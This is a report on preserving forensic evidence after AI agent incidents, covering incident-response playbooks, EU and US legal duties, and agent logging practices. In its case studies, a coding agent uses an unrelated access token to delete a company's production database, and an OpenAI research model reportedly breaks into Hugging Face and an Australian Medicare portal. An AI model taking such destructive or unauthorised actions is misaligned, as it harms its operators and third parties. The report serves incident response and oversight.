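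The formula assumes that finding the cause leads to an effective fix, that the incident recurs at most once, and that each hour of delay costs the same. But an outage at a car rental counter may cost little overnight and much more on Saturday morning. The formula also treats a certain loss of $6,000 as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of losing $60,000, which would be wrong for a company that could not survive the larger loss.

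The calculation leaves out how useful the evidence is to other people, such as the model's provider or other companies running the same agent, and to the repair itself. Without the session file, for example, a team may not know that the agent also changed a second database. A legal duty to keep records or leave a system unaltered can override the calculation.

Nobody can estimate these quantities well ten minutes into an incident, but a team can agree in advance on the hourly cost of an outage for each important service and on a maximum delay for copying. The responder then only has to judge whether the copy will finish within that limit.

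### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS case is useful because both the founder and the hosting company, Railway, published accounts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder, describes how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch while working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway with a single request. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

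Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms the request. Deleting a volume through Railway's dashboard started a 48-hour grace period, but deleting one through its API took effect immediately. Less than two weeks earlier, a Railway employee had told another customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such a deletion was permanent.

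Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. By the time Crane wrote his account on Saturday, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their data. He spent that day helping them rebuild bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and email confirmations. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

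Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his post with the date Monday, 27 April, possibly because of a difference in time zones. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the customer got all the data back.

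Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Those 30 minutes cover only the last step of the recovery, since PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days. It is also unclear when Cooper first understood the problem, which a log with times would show. Crane's Saturday post quotes a reply from Cooper but also complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, and on Sunday Crane praised him for stepping in "the moment he found out".

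The first-hand accounts also disagree about a likely contributing cause. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. These claims are partly compatible, because a token limited to one project might still permit every operation within it. The record of how Crane created the token would be good evidence on this point.

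Secondary reports introduced further errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent used an AWS key and then tracked down the backups separately. Both first-hand accounts describe a Railway token and a single request. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operated Cursor, but Anthropic supplied only the model. An investigator who started from either article would ask the wrong company for logs.

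Restoring the database probably would not have overwritten the agent's session. Abdelwahab places the token on the user's own machine, so the session was probably there too, while the damage was on Railway's servers. Both accounts include the exact deletion request, and Crane also published the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence of the cause. Neither account mentions a saved copy of the full trajectory, the context at the moment of deletion, or Railway's request logs. Crane wrote that his company was documenting everything, so it may have kept more than it published.

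If PocketOS had followed the order above, it would have revoked the token first, because the deletion was over but the agent could still have used the token on something else. Then one person would have left Cursor open and copied its session files, which should take minutes, while another began the restore. Copying the files would hardly have delayed customers, so it would have been worthwhile on any reasonable estimate of the evidence's value.

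Deciding what to do with the old backup was harder. PocketOS was right to restore it, even with three months of data missing, because renters were arriving on Saturday. But new bookings entered into the restored database created a second set of live data, which had to be reconciled with the full recovery on Sunday. Restoring into a new volume and asking Railway to preserve everything connected with the old one would have kept both the evidence and the best chance of recovery. The dashboard and Railway's usual answer both misleadingly suggested that nothing was left to preserve.

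Railway has since applied the 48-hour grace period to deletions made through the programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab summarises the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The delay also keeps the damaged data available to investigators for two days, even if nobody remembers to copy it.

### How published playbooks order the steps

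The published playbooks for AI incidents do not agree on when to copy evidence, and some contradict themselves.

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, covers containment, then eradication, then recovery. For a compromised model that an organisation built itself, the containment steps include removing the container. Forensic preservation appears only later, under post-incident activity. A team that followed the steps literally would delete the container's files and local logs before trying to preserve them. However, OWASP presents the guide as a supplement to ordinary incident procedures, and the guide's section on detecting attacks calls for collecting and preserving logs.

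CoSAI puts forensic copies before containment. Taken literally, that order would let an agent keep deleting files while someone copies a disk. CoSAI also lists resetting memory and purging conversation history as containment measures for models with memory, although its guidance in the same table is to contain without destroying evidence. Its sample playbook for a poisoned memory has a better sequence. The team suspends access to the affected memory, sends analysts a snapshot and the trace logs, and examines the content before deleting or relabeling it.

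| Playbook | When it copies evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | After recovery, apart from logs collected during detection | Removing a container comes before preserving its contents |
| CoSAI | Before containment | Resetting memory counts as containment |
| AI Investigations | After revoking access and, if necessary, suspending the agent | Untested, and watching an active agent can be costly |
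| Agent Axiom | Straight after stopping or narrowing the risky activity | Assumes that the team already has detailed tracing |
| Aona AI | After isolation, but logs before revocation if possible | The exception reverses the order of its own steps |

Government guidance varies as well. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* lists the duties of an agency's information security officer as securing the affected systems, preserving digital evidence, investigating and then containing. The list may not be a strict sequence, but an officer who finished investigating before containing an active agent would be making a serious mistake. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises responders to contain the incident first, then work out its scope from logs they have already collected, and only then eradicate and recover.

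According to Agent Axiom, a local fix is acceptable only if the team understands how far the damage extends, can isolate the risky part, and knows exactly which configuration was active. Otherwise, teams more often roll back the whole system. They therefore tend to choose a full rollback, which erases the most evidence, when they know least about what happened. This makes a quick copy beforehand especially valuable.

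Some playbooks set deadlines by severity instead. An early OWASP draft on malicious agent skills (add-on instructions and tools), as described by the consultancy RockCyber, allows one hour to respond to active exploitation in production and up to a week for a finding with no immediate risk. A week may be reasonable for the repair, but it is too long to wait before copying evidence, since OpenClaw can delete its runtime logs after a day. The team should copy those logs on the day of the finding, even if it does the repair later in the week.

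## Legal duties to keep, leave unaltered and delete records

The relevant laws mostly require a company to report certain incidents, keep certain records, or delete personal data it no longer needs. Few specify whether it must copy evidence or repair damage first. A session file can fall under several of these duties at once, depending on what the agent was for, where the affected people live and whether anyone is likely to sue.

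### What Article 73 of the EU AI Act forbids

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, comes closest to making the forensic rule law. High-risk systems are those built into regulated products listed in Annex I or used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 would not normally cover a coding agent that deletes a shop's orders table.

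The provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several member states. The provider may submit an incomplete report first.

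Paragraph 6 then requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not "perform any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Read literally, this restriction is modest. The provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission, so it could make the change a minute after notifying them. The restriction protects the AI system but not the database the agent damaged, even though both may be on the same disk. Its wording also covers only investigations, such as an engineer editing the prompt to see whether the fault goes away.

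The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) takes the broader view that any change that could hamper the authorities' assessment requires notice. Its examples include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. On that view, a provider would have to give notice before redeploying an agent with a new prompt or reimaging the machine that holds its logs. The draft is not binding, but giving notice takes so little effort that providers should probably follow the broader reading anyway.

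It is also unclear when the restriction begins. Paragraph 6 opens with "Following the reporting", so a provider might argue that it can alter the system freely until it reports, possibly for 15 days. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, and a provider that rebuilt its system before reporting would have trouble justifying it.

### Why containment is still allowed

Neither reading forbids containment. The paragraph that restricts alterations also requires corrective action without delay, which a provider could hardly take if it had to leave a harmful system running unchanged. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Pausing an agent or revoking its credentials also leaves its files intact.

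The difficult cases are corrections that destroy evidence, such as deleting a false note from an agent's memory. Before deleting such a note, the provider should copy it and then notify the authority. Article 73 contains no express exception for emergencies, but a provider can send the authority a one-line message in almost any emergency.

The restriction can also apply to deployers. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, and a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. A hospital or bank could therefore take on the provider's duties one day after the incident, while its staff are still restoring systems.

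Restoration can also affect whether an incident is reportable. Under the draft guidance, the loss of patient records, civil registries or financial transactions is irreversible if nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them, so a good backup might take an incident out of the two-day category. But under the draft, the team should still send an initial report within two days if it is unclear whether the disruption is reversible.

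### What the logging duties leave open

Three other articles concern the logs themselves. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after release, and monitoring its operation. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers.

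The Act specifies the contents of logs only for certain biometric systems, which must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the three articles prescribe no fields for tool calls, memory writes or the delegation of work between agents. A provider could therefore argue that a log of start times and error codes complies, although it would be of little use in finding out why an agent deleted a table.

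The minimum retention period also leaves gaps. It covers only logs that the company controls, so a deployer whose agent runs on someone else's platform may have little to keep. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can shorten the period. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that six months may run out before anyone recognises an attacker's gradual compromise. If someone plants a false note in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in August, a company that deletes its logs after six months will have the August transcript but not the January one.

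### Providers of the most capable models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Under Article 55, their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

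Most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance. Under Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, they have two days to make an initial report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five on a serious cybersecurity breach, ten on a death, and 15 on most other serious harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. Signatories keep this documentation for at least five years.

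This is much more useful for investigating an agent than the logging articles, because the reports must include the inputs. Pustozerova and colleagues note that, according to the code itself, nobody can reconstruct an incident purely in retrospect.

It is less clear which incidents the duties cover. OpenAI attributed the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face mainly to an unreleased internal research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Article 55 duties apply once a provider places a model on the market, so they may not cover that model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. OpenAI did disclose the incident to the AI Office. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about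 safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Two US states have narrower rules for developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a deleted database would not normally qualify. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting. Neither law has an equivalent of the AI Act's restriction on altering the system.

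### Which duties apply now

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed much of the AI Act, including the logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

In practice, Article 73 seems likely to cover few systems, if any, before December 2027. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk have been postponed, and the Omnibus also exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

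| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious incident and give notice before altering the system (AI Act, Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 formally, probably December 2027 in practice |
| Record events and keep logs for six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
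| Track, document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Report critical safety incidents (SB 53) | Developers of the largest models, in California | 1 January 2026 |
| Report safety incidents (RAISE Act) | Large developers, in New York | 1 January 2027 |

An auditor reviewing an incident from 2026 can recommend keeping logs for six months as good practice, but should not call their absence a breach of the AI Act. Other laws may already apply. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, operators of essential services must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must include the likely root cause, which an operator may be unable to identify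 if it restores its systems without copying anything first.

The Omnibus also authorized the AI Office to order companies to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, a power that resembles a court's preservation order. It applies to systems under the Office's direct supervision, mainly those that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. Providers of these systems will also send their Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

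### Duties to delete

An agent's trajectory can contain a lot of personal data from the emails, tickets or customer records the agent opened. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask for their data to be erased, and the organisation normally has a month to respond.

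The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase personal data where keeping it is necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, or to comply with EU or national law. Suppose an agent deletes the orders table after reading 40 customer emails, and two weeks later one of those customers asks the company to erase their data. The company can probably keep the email in its evidence copy if it expects a dispute over the deletion. It would find it harder to justify keeping an image of the whole server, including data on thousands of unrelated customers, for years in case it proves useful.

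Duties to delete records favour small, well-chosen copies. A company that has to take a full image can restrict access to it, record the reason for keeping it, and set a date for deleting whatever the investigation did not need.

The GDPR limits what personal data a company may keep, but it also treats the accidental loss of such data as a breach. The company may therefore have to report the missing orders table to the data protection authority within 72 hours. It must document the facts, effects and remedies of every breach, even one too minor to report, and must be able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident.

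### Retention periods and zero data retention

Routine deletion settings probably destroy more evidence than erasure requests do. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days and to keep API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days to check for abuse. A deployer that kept no records of its own and found a problem six weeks later could not expect OpenAI to still have the text.

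Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store the customer's prompts and responses after answering. Companies that handle medical or financial data often want such a contract because data that nobody stored cannot leak or end up in someone else's lawsuit. But after an incident, the deployer's own harness holds the only copy of what the model received. Some features, such as stored files, may fall outside the contract, so the deployer should check the terms for each feature before assuming that the provider has nothing.

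A company with a zero retention contract therefore has more reason than others to log its agents' sessions itself. But it then has GDPR duties for those logs, and some companies sign such contracts partly to avoid those duties.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

Courts can override deletion settings. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the newspaper and other publishers later complained that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT output that might show copying. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including any that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June.

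The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without a zero-retention contract, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. The logs it had already set aside remained available for the lawsuit.

The case shows what a preservation order can do, although no agent had damaged anything. The order could not bring back logs that OpenAI had already deleted or preserve prompts that the company never stored. A deployer investigating its own agent in August 2025 would have gained little from the order, because OpenAI kept the extra logs for the litigation, not as an archive for its customers.

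The order may also have conflicted with the GDPR, whose exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member state law. An American order does not qualify by itself, so OpenAI would have had to rely on another ground, such as the exception for legal claims.

### Once litigation is foreseeable

A company may have to preserve evidence long before a judge orders it to. In US federal courts, the duty begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a series of rulings from 2003 and 2004, established the usual practice. The party suspends routine deletion and issues a "litigation hold", which tells the people and departments with relevant records not to destroy them. The rules in England are similar, and lawyers there must tell their clients to preserve documents as soon as litigation is contemplated.

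When an agent deletes a customer's data or enters another organisation's system, litigation is often foreseeable from the first day. A letter demanding that records be preserved can remove any remaining doubt. The Next Web reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena a few weeks later.

A legal hold on an agent's records has to cover software as well as people. An email asking staff not to delete anything will not stop a logger that removes files after 24 hours or a container platform that discards old containers. Someone has to turn off the automatic deletion or copy the files before it happens. Outside parties generally have no duty to preserve records for a dispute that does not involve them, so the company should ask the model provider and any affected services in writing, on the same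 day, to keep their logs.

A litigation hold doesn't forbid restoring a damaged system. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to remedy the harm. The most severe sanctions, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, require that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A team would be in a strong position if it copied the session folder, noted why it could not wait for a disk image and then restored the server. Rolling everything back and writing nothing down might be just as innocent, but the team would find that harder to show.

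### When logs expire before the victim knows

All these duties depend on someone knowing that an incident has happened. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the intrusion 12 weeks after it happened.

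The table compares three illustrative log retention periods with the dates in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's account and press reports. The periods do not describe either organisation's systems.

| Date (2026) | Days since access | Event | Effect on logs from 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | The model enters the portal | |
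| 18 July | 30 | | 30-day logs expire |
| Mid-August | about 58 | OpenAI finds the activity in a review of earlier training and evaluation runs | |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox | |
| 11 September | 85 | Someone at the agency reads the email | |
| 15 September | 89 | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority | |
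| 16 September | 90 | | 90-day logs expire |
| 22 September | 96 | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | |
| 18 December | 183 | | Six-month logs expire |

If the agency had kept logs for 30 days, it would have lost its record of the intrusion almost two months before learning about it. If it had kept them for 90 days, it would have had five days after reading the email to stop the deletion. Otherwise, the logs would have expired six days before it asked OpenAI for details. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in this case, with about three months to spare.

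OpenAI evidently kept its own records for more than 30 days, since it could still identify the activity in August and describe the method in September. But the agency would need its own server logs to check whether OpenAI's account was complete and whether anyone else had used the same weakness.

The delay between mid-August and 10 September was the easiest to avoid. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short message in mid-August with the date, the portal's address and a request to keep all logs would have given the agency about a month before 90-day logs expired. The AI Act's incomplete first report serves much the same purpose, but it goes to a regulator. Anyone who discovers that their agent has entered someone else's system should immediately send such a warning to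 the owner's security contact and check that someone has read it.

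## Capturing the evidence in order and keeping it intact

Companies usually keep logs for weeks or months, but some evidence of an agent's run disappears within seconds. The traditional order of volatility is of limited help because it ranks storage media, from processor registers to archives, while an agent's most short-lived evidence is text passing between programs. In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed an order of volatility for AI systems that follows the stages of running and training a model.

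| Layer, most volatile first | Who can usually reach it | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory (the model's intermediate results on its GPUs) | Whoever runs the model, usually the provider | Instrumentation installed before the incident |
| 2. Assembled context | The deployer, or the provider if it keeps prompts | Logging, or interception on the way to the model |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | The deployer; an outside service sees its own side | A proxy or network capture that is already running |
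| 4. Main memory of the machine running the model or harness | Whoever controls the machine | A memory image, though few tools can interpret it |
| 5. Serving and inference logs | The deployer and the provider, each for its own | Export, if logging was on |
| 6. The document store the agent searches | The deployer | A snapshot taken before the store changes |
| 7. Agent traces and agent memory | The deployer | Copying the files, if the harness saves them |
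| 8. Model weights and checkpoints | The provider, or anyone if the weights are public | Copying and hashing |
| 9. Training data and its history | The original developer | Usually only on request |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also classify investigators by their access. White-box investigators have the model's weights and training data, as a provider does when it examines its own model. Deployers usually have grey-box access, meaning logs, prompts, document stores and tool-call traces but not the model. An outside regulator often starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs, outputs and timing. Real cases often mix these levels. For example, a company that runs a public model on its own servers has the weights but not the training data.

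An investigator's access limits what they can conclude. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case of a fraudulent financial assistant, the provider traces the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The financial firm can show that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show that the assistant misbehaved systematically, but not why.

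They call the underlying problem the volatility–reachability inversion. The evidence that disappears soonest usually survives only if someone was already recording it, and the most durable evidence usually belongs to the provider or developer. The deployer is often the first to notice the damage but can reach mainly the layers of evidence in between.

The inversion matters most when the cause lies in the model's training. It matters less if, for example, the agent deleted the orders table because its settings contained the wrong database address. The deployer has the settings file and the transcript, and these may be enough to explain the deletion.

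### Where the order needs adjusting

Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their workflow as a starting point and have not tested it on a body of real investigations. Some positions in their order are doubtful.

They put accelerator memory first because a model server may overwrite it within or between requests. This memory includes the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to reprocess earlier text. Operators can also move the cache out of accelerator memory. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) measures how quickly servers can reload it from main memory and from solid-state drives. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes services that keep it in persistent storage, and three attacks that try to reconstruct a user's input from the cache and the model's weights. That paper is about privacy, so its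 methods might or might not help an investigation. Still, a deployer that runs its own model should check where the cache is stored before restarting the server.

The later layers mix evidence with very different lifetimes. Agent traces are in layer 7, even though some are short-lived. By default, OpenClaw may remove an entry from its register of subagents (the temporary helpers an agent starts for part of a task) 60 minutes after creating it, and agent memory can change with the next message. A responder who followed the order literally might export a server log that would be kept for another month while entries in the register expired.

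A deployer should therefore record when each of its systems deletes data and use those times to correct the general order of capture. *When the AI lies to its own logs*, a forensic practitioner's blog post, warns that relevant data often expires after 7 to 30 days, though it gives no source for the figure.

### Where OpenClaw keeps its traces

Gruber and Hilgert's April 2026 study shows what a deployer can recover from a real agent's disk. They compared disk images of version 2026.2.2-3, filtered out the operating system's own activity, and checked the remaining changes against what they had asked the agent to do. This let them confirm which file recorded which action.

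Except for the runtime logs, the locations below are inside OpenClaw's hidden folder, `.openclaw`.

| Location | Contents | What can happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| `agents/<id>/sessions/*.jsonl` | Conversation, available reasoning text, tool calls and results | Survives deletion of the session under a new name |
| `agents/<id>/sessions/sessions.json` | Index linking sessions to transcripts, with model and channel | Loses the entry when a user deletes a session |
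| `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | Runtime events and lists of available tools | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours when its logger starts |
| `subagents/runs.json` | Tasks given to subagents, with start and end times | Entries may go at once or after 60 minutes |
| `cron/` | Scheduled jobs and their run history | The agent can add jobs |
| `workspace/*.md`, `workspace/memory/` | Standing instructions and notes | The agent or a person can edit them |
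| `memory/<id>.sqlite` | Searchable index of the notes | May keep text that someone has deleted from the notes |
| `openclaw.json` and its backups | Settings, permissions and some keys | New settings replace old ones, but backups show some earlier versions |
| `media/inbound/` | Files that users sent | |

The session transcripts were the richest source of evidence. Each entry has an identifier and refers to its parent entry, so an investigator can follow the sequence. The transcripts also record any change of model during a session, which matters if two models worked on the same task.

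Investigators can easily misread agent transcripts. When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the task as a message from the "user", although the parent agent wrote it. An investigator who reads only that file might blame a person for the agent's instruction. The parent session contains the call that created the subagent, so investigators need both files. Transcripts can also include reasoning text and tool details that the user never saw on screen, so they do not by themselves show what the user knew.

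OpenClaw does not save the assembled context or an explicit record of which capabilities were available at each moment. Its runtime logs list the tools for a run but do not include the session, so an investigator has to match the logs to sessions by time. Gruber and Hilgert did not measure how long the traces last or examine companion devices such as phones.

Repeated runs produced the same folders and settings files but different reasoning and tool choices. The list of locations should therefore be useful for other installations of that version, although OpenClaw changes quickly. Gruber and Hilgert have published a tool that extracts the files automatically.

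### A capture procedure for deployers

The steps below suit a company whose agent runs on a machine the company controls, once nobody is in immediate danger. One person should start the last step while a colleague starts the first, because other organisations' deletion schedules are already running.

1. Pause the agent's container or virtual machine and note the time. If the platform can snapshot memory as well as disk, take that snapshot now. Specialised tools for reading an agent's memory are immature, but the context is text, so searching the snapshot for a phrase from the transcript may find it.

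2. Copy the session files to storage outside the machine. Include the session index, sessions that a user has deleted, subagent records and runtime logs. If a proxy or gateway logs requests to the model, export those too, because they contain the context as the harness sent it.

3. Export the logs of every tool and service the agent used, such as the database, email system and cloud account. Start well before the damage, since the agent may have stored a misleading note days earlier.

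4. Copy the agent's memory and its document store. A SQLite database may keep recent changes in a companion file, so copy every file with the same base name. If the document store is too large, save at least the passages the agent retrieved and the version of the index.

5. Record the configuration and permissions before anyone changes them. This includes the system prompt, tool definitions, model identifier, approval rules and the scope of each credential. Permissions often sit in a cloud provider's console, so a disk image would miss them.

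6. Image the host's disk if the expected benefit justifies the delay. An image also captures files that nobody thought to list.

7. Ask the model provider and affected services in writing to preserve their records. Give them the account, the time window in universal time (UTC), any request identifiers and the model name, and ask which version answered.

Service logs come after the session files because they are often on machines that the restore will not touch. In OpenClaw, copying the whole hidden folder and the log directory covers step 2 and much of steps 4 and 5 in one operation. If the restore will not touch anything else on the list, it can start as soon as that copy is complete. The copy will contain working keys and access tokens, so the team should restrict access to it from the start.

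Step 7 may be slow because an outside investigator depends on providers' cooperation, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard way for providers to disclose evidence. A provider can more easily agree to preserve records than to disclose them, since it only has to stop deleting them while the parties discuss who may see them.

### What to log before an incident

Step 2 works much better if the context is already in a log. Many teams rely on general monitoring software for this logging, but its default settings may leave out the evidence they need.

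OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for monitoring data. Its tools record each operation as a "span" with a start, an end and descriptive fields. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, tools by default record details about a model call but not its text.

| Recorded by default, if available | Recorded only if someone turns it on |
|---|---|
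| Model requested and model that answered | System prompt |
| Token counts and the reason the model stopped | Messages sent to the model and its output |
| Tool name and call identifier | Tool arguments and results |
| Identifier of the document source | Search text and documents retrieved |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Definitions of the available tools |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version, and again makes the text optional. A default trace of the orders table's loss could therefore show that the agent used a shell tool at 10:42 but not which command it ran. Some fields in the left-hand column are only recommended, so a product can follow the conventions without recording all of them.

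This OpenTelemetry default makes sense because prompts and results can be very large and often contain personal data, and many engineers who need to see response times don't need to read customers' emails. For production systems where size or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and recording only a reference to it in the span. The team can then give investigators access to the text without opening it to everyone who uses the monitoring dashboard.

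The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. A team should run a test task and check what its tools saved, rather than rely on a claim that a product supports OpenTelemetry.

For agents that can cause damage, the list in tianpan.co's *The Agent Flight Recorder* is a better minimum. It includes the exact model version, the full context, the rendered system prompt, tool definitions, sampling settings, and complete tool arguments and results. The post warns against two common monitoring practices, keeping only a sample of requests and cutting off long entries, and rules out both for tools that write, send, pay or delete. Either practice can lose the one tool result that led to a deletion.

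*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds to the record who approved an action, which rules the software checked, and which other agent delegated the task. It also separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran, which helps when a harness changes a request before running it, for instance by filling in a default database name.

The two lists differ on reasoning text. The tianpan.co list includes whatever the provider returns, while Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. It seems sensible to keep reasoning text under restricted access where the contract allows, but not to rely on it in place of the context and tool calls.

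### What full logging costs to store

Saving the full context at every step takes little storage, even though each request repeats most of the previous one. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and its context averages 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The log would contain 10 million tokens, which take up about 40 MB at roughly four bytes each.

If the context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens without being cut, the harness can save each new piece once. At 4 bytes per token, the run then takes about 0.4 MB, a hundredth of what full copies of the context would take. For a company with 1,000 such runs a day, six months of logs would need about 7.3 TB with full copies, or 73 GB when saving only the new pieces.

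The smaller log is reliable only if the harness also records each time it shortens the context. For example, if it replaces the oldest 60,000 tokens with a 2,000-token summary at step 120, the log must contain the summary and show exactly which text it replaced. Otherwise, an investigator who joined the logged additions together would rebuild a context that the model never received. The harness must also log any change to the system prompt, tool definitions or stored notes that it inserts.

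A simple safeguard is to compute a hash of the complete context at each step. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 200 of them add only 6.4 KB. An investigator can rebuild the context from the logged additions and check whether its hash matches at each step. If a hash does not match, something is missing from the log, and the investigator can start looking at the first mismatch.

Saving full tool results may take extra storage. If a query returns 50 MB and the harness passes only the first 10,000 characters to the model, the context log contains only the part the model saw. A team may reasonably save the full result for only some tools, but it should always record when the harness has cut a result.

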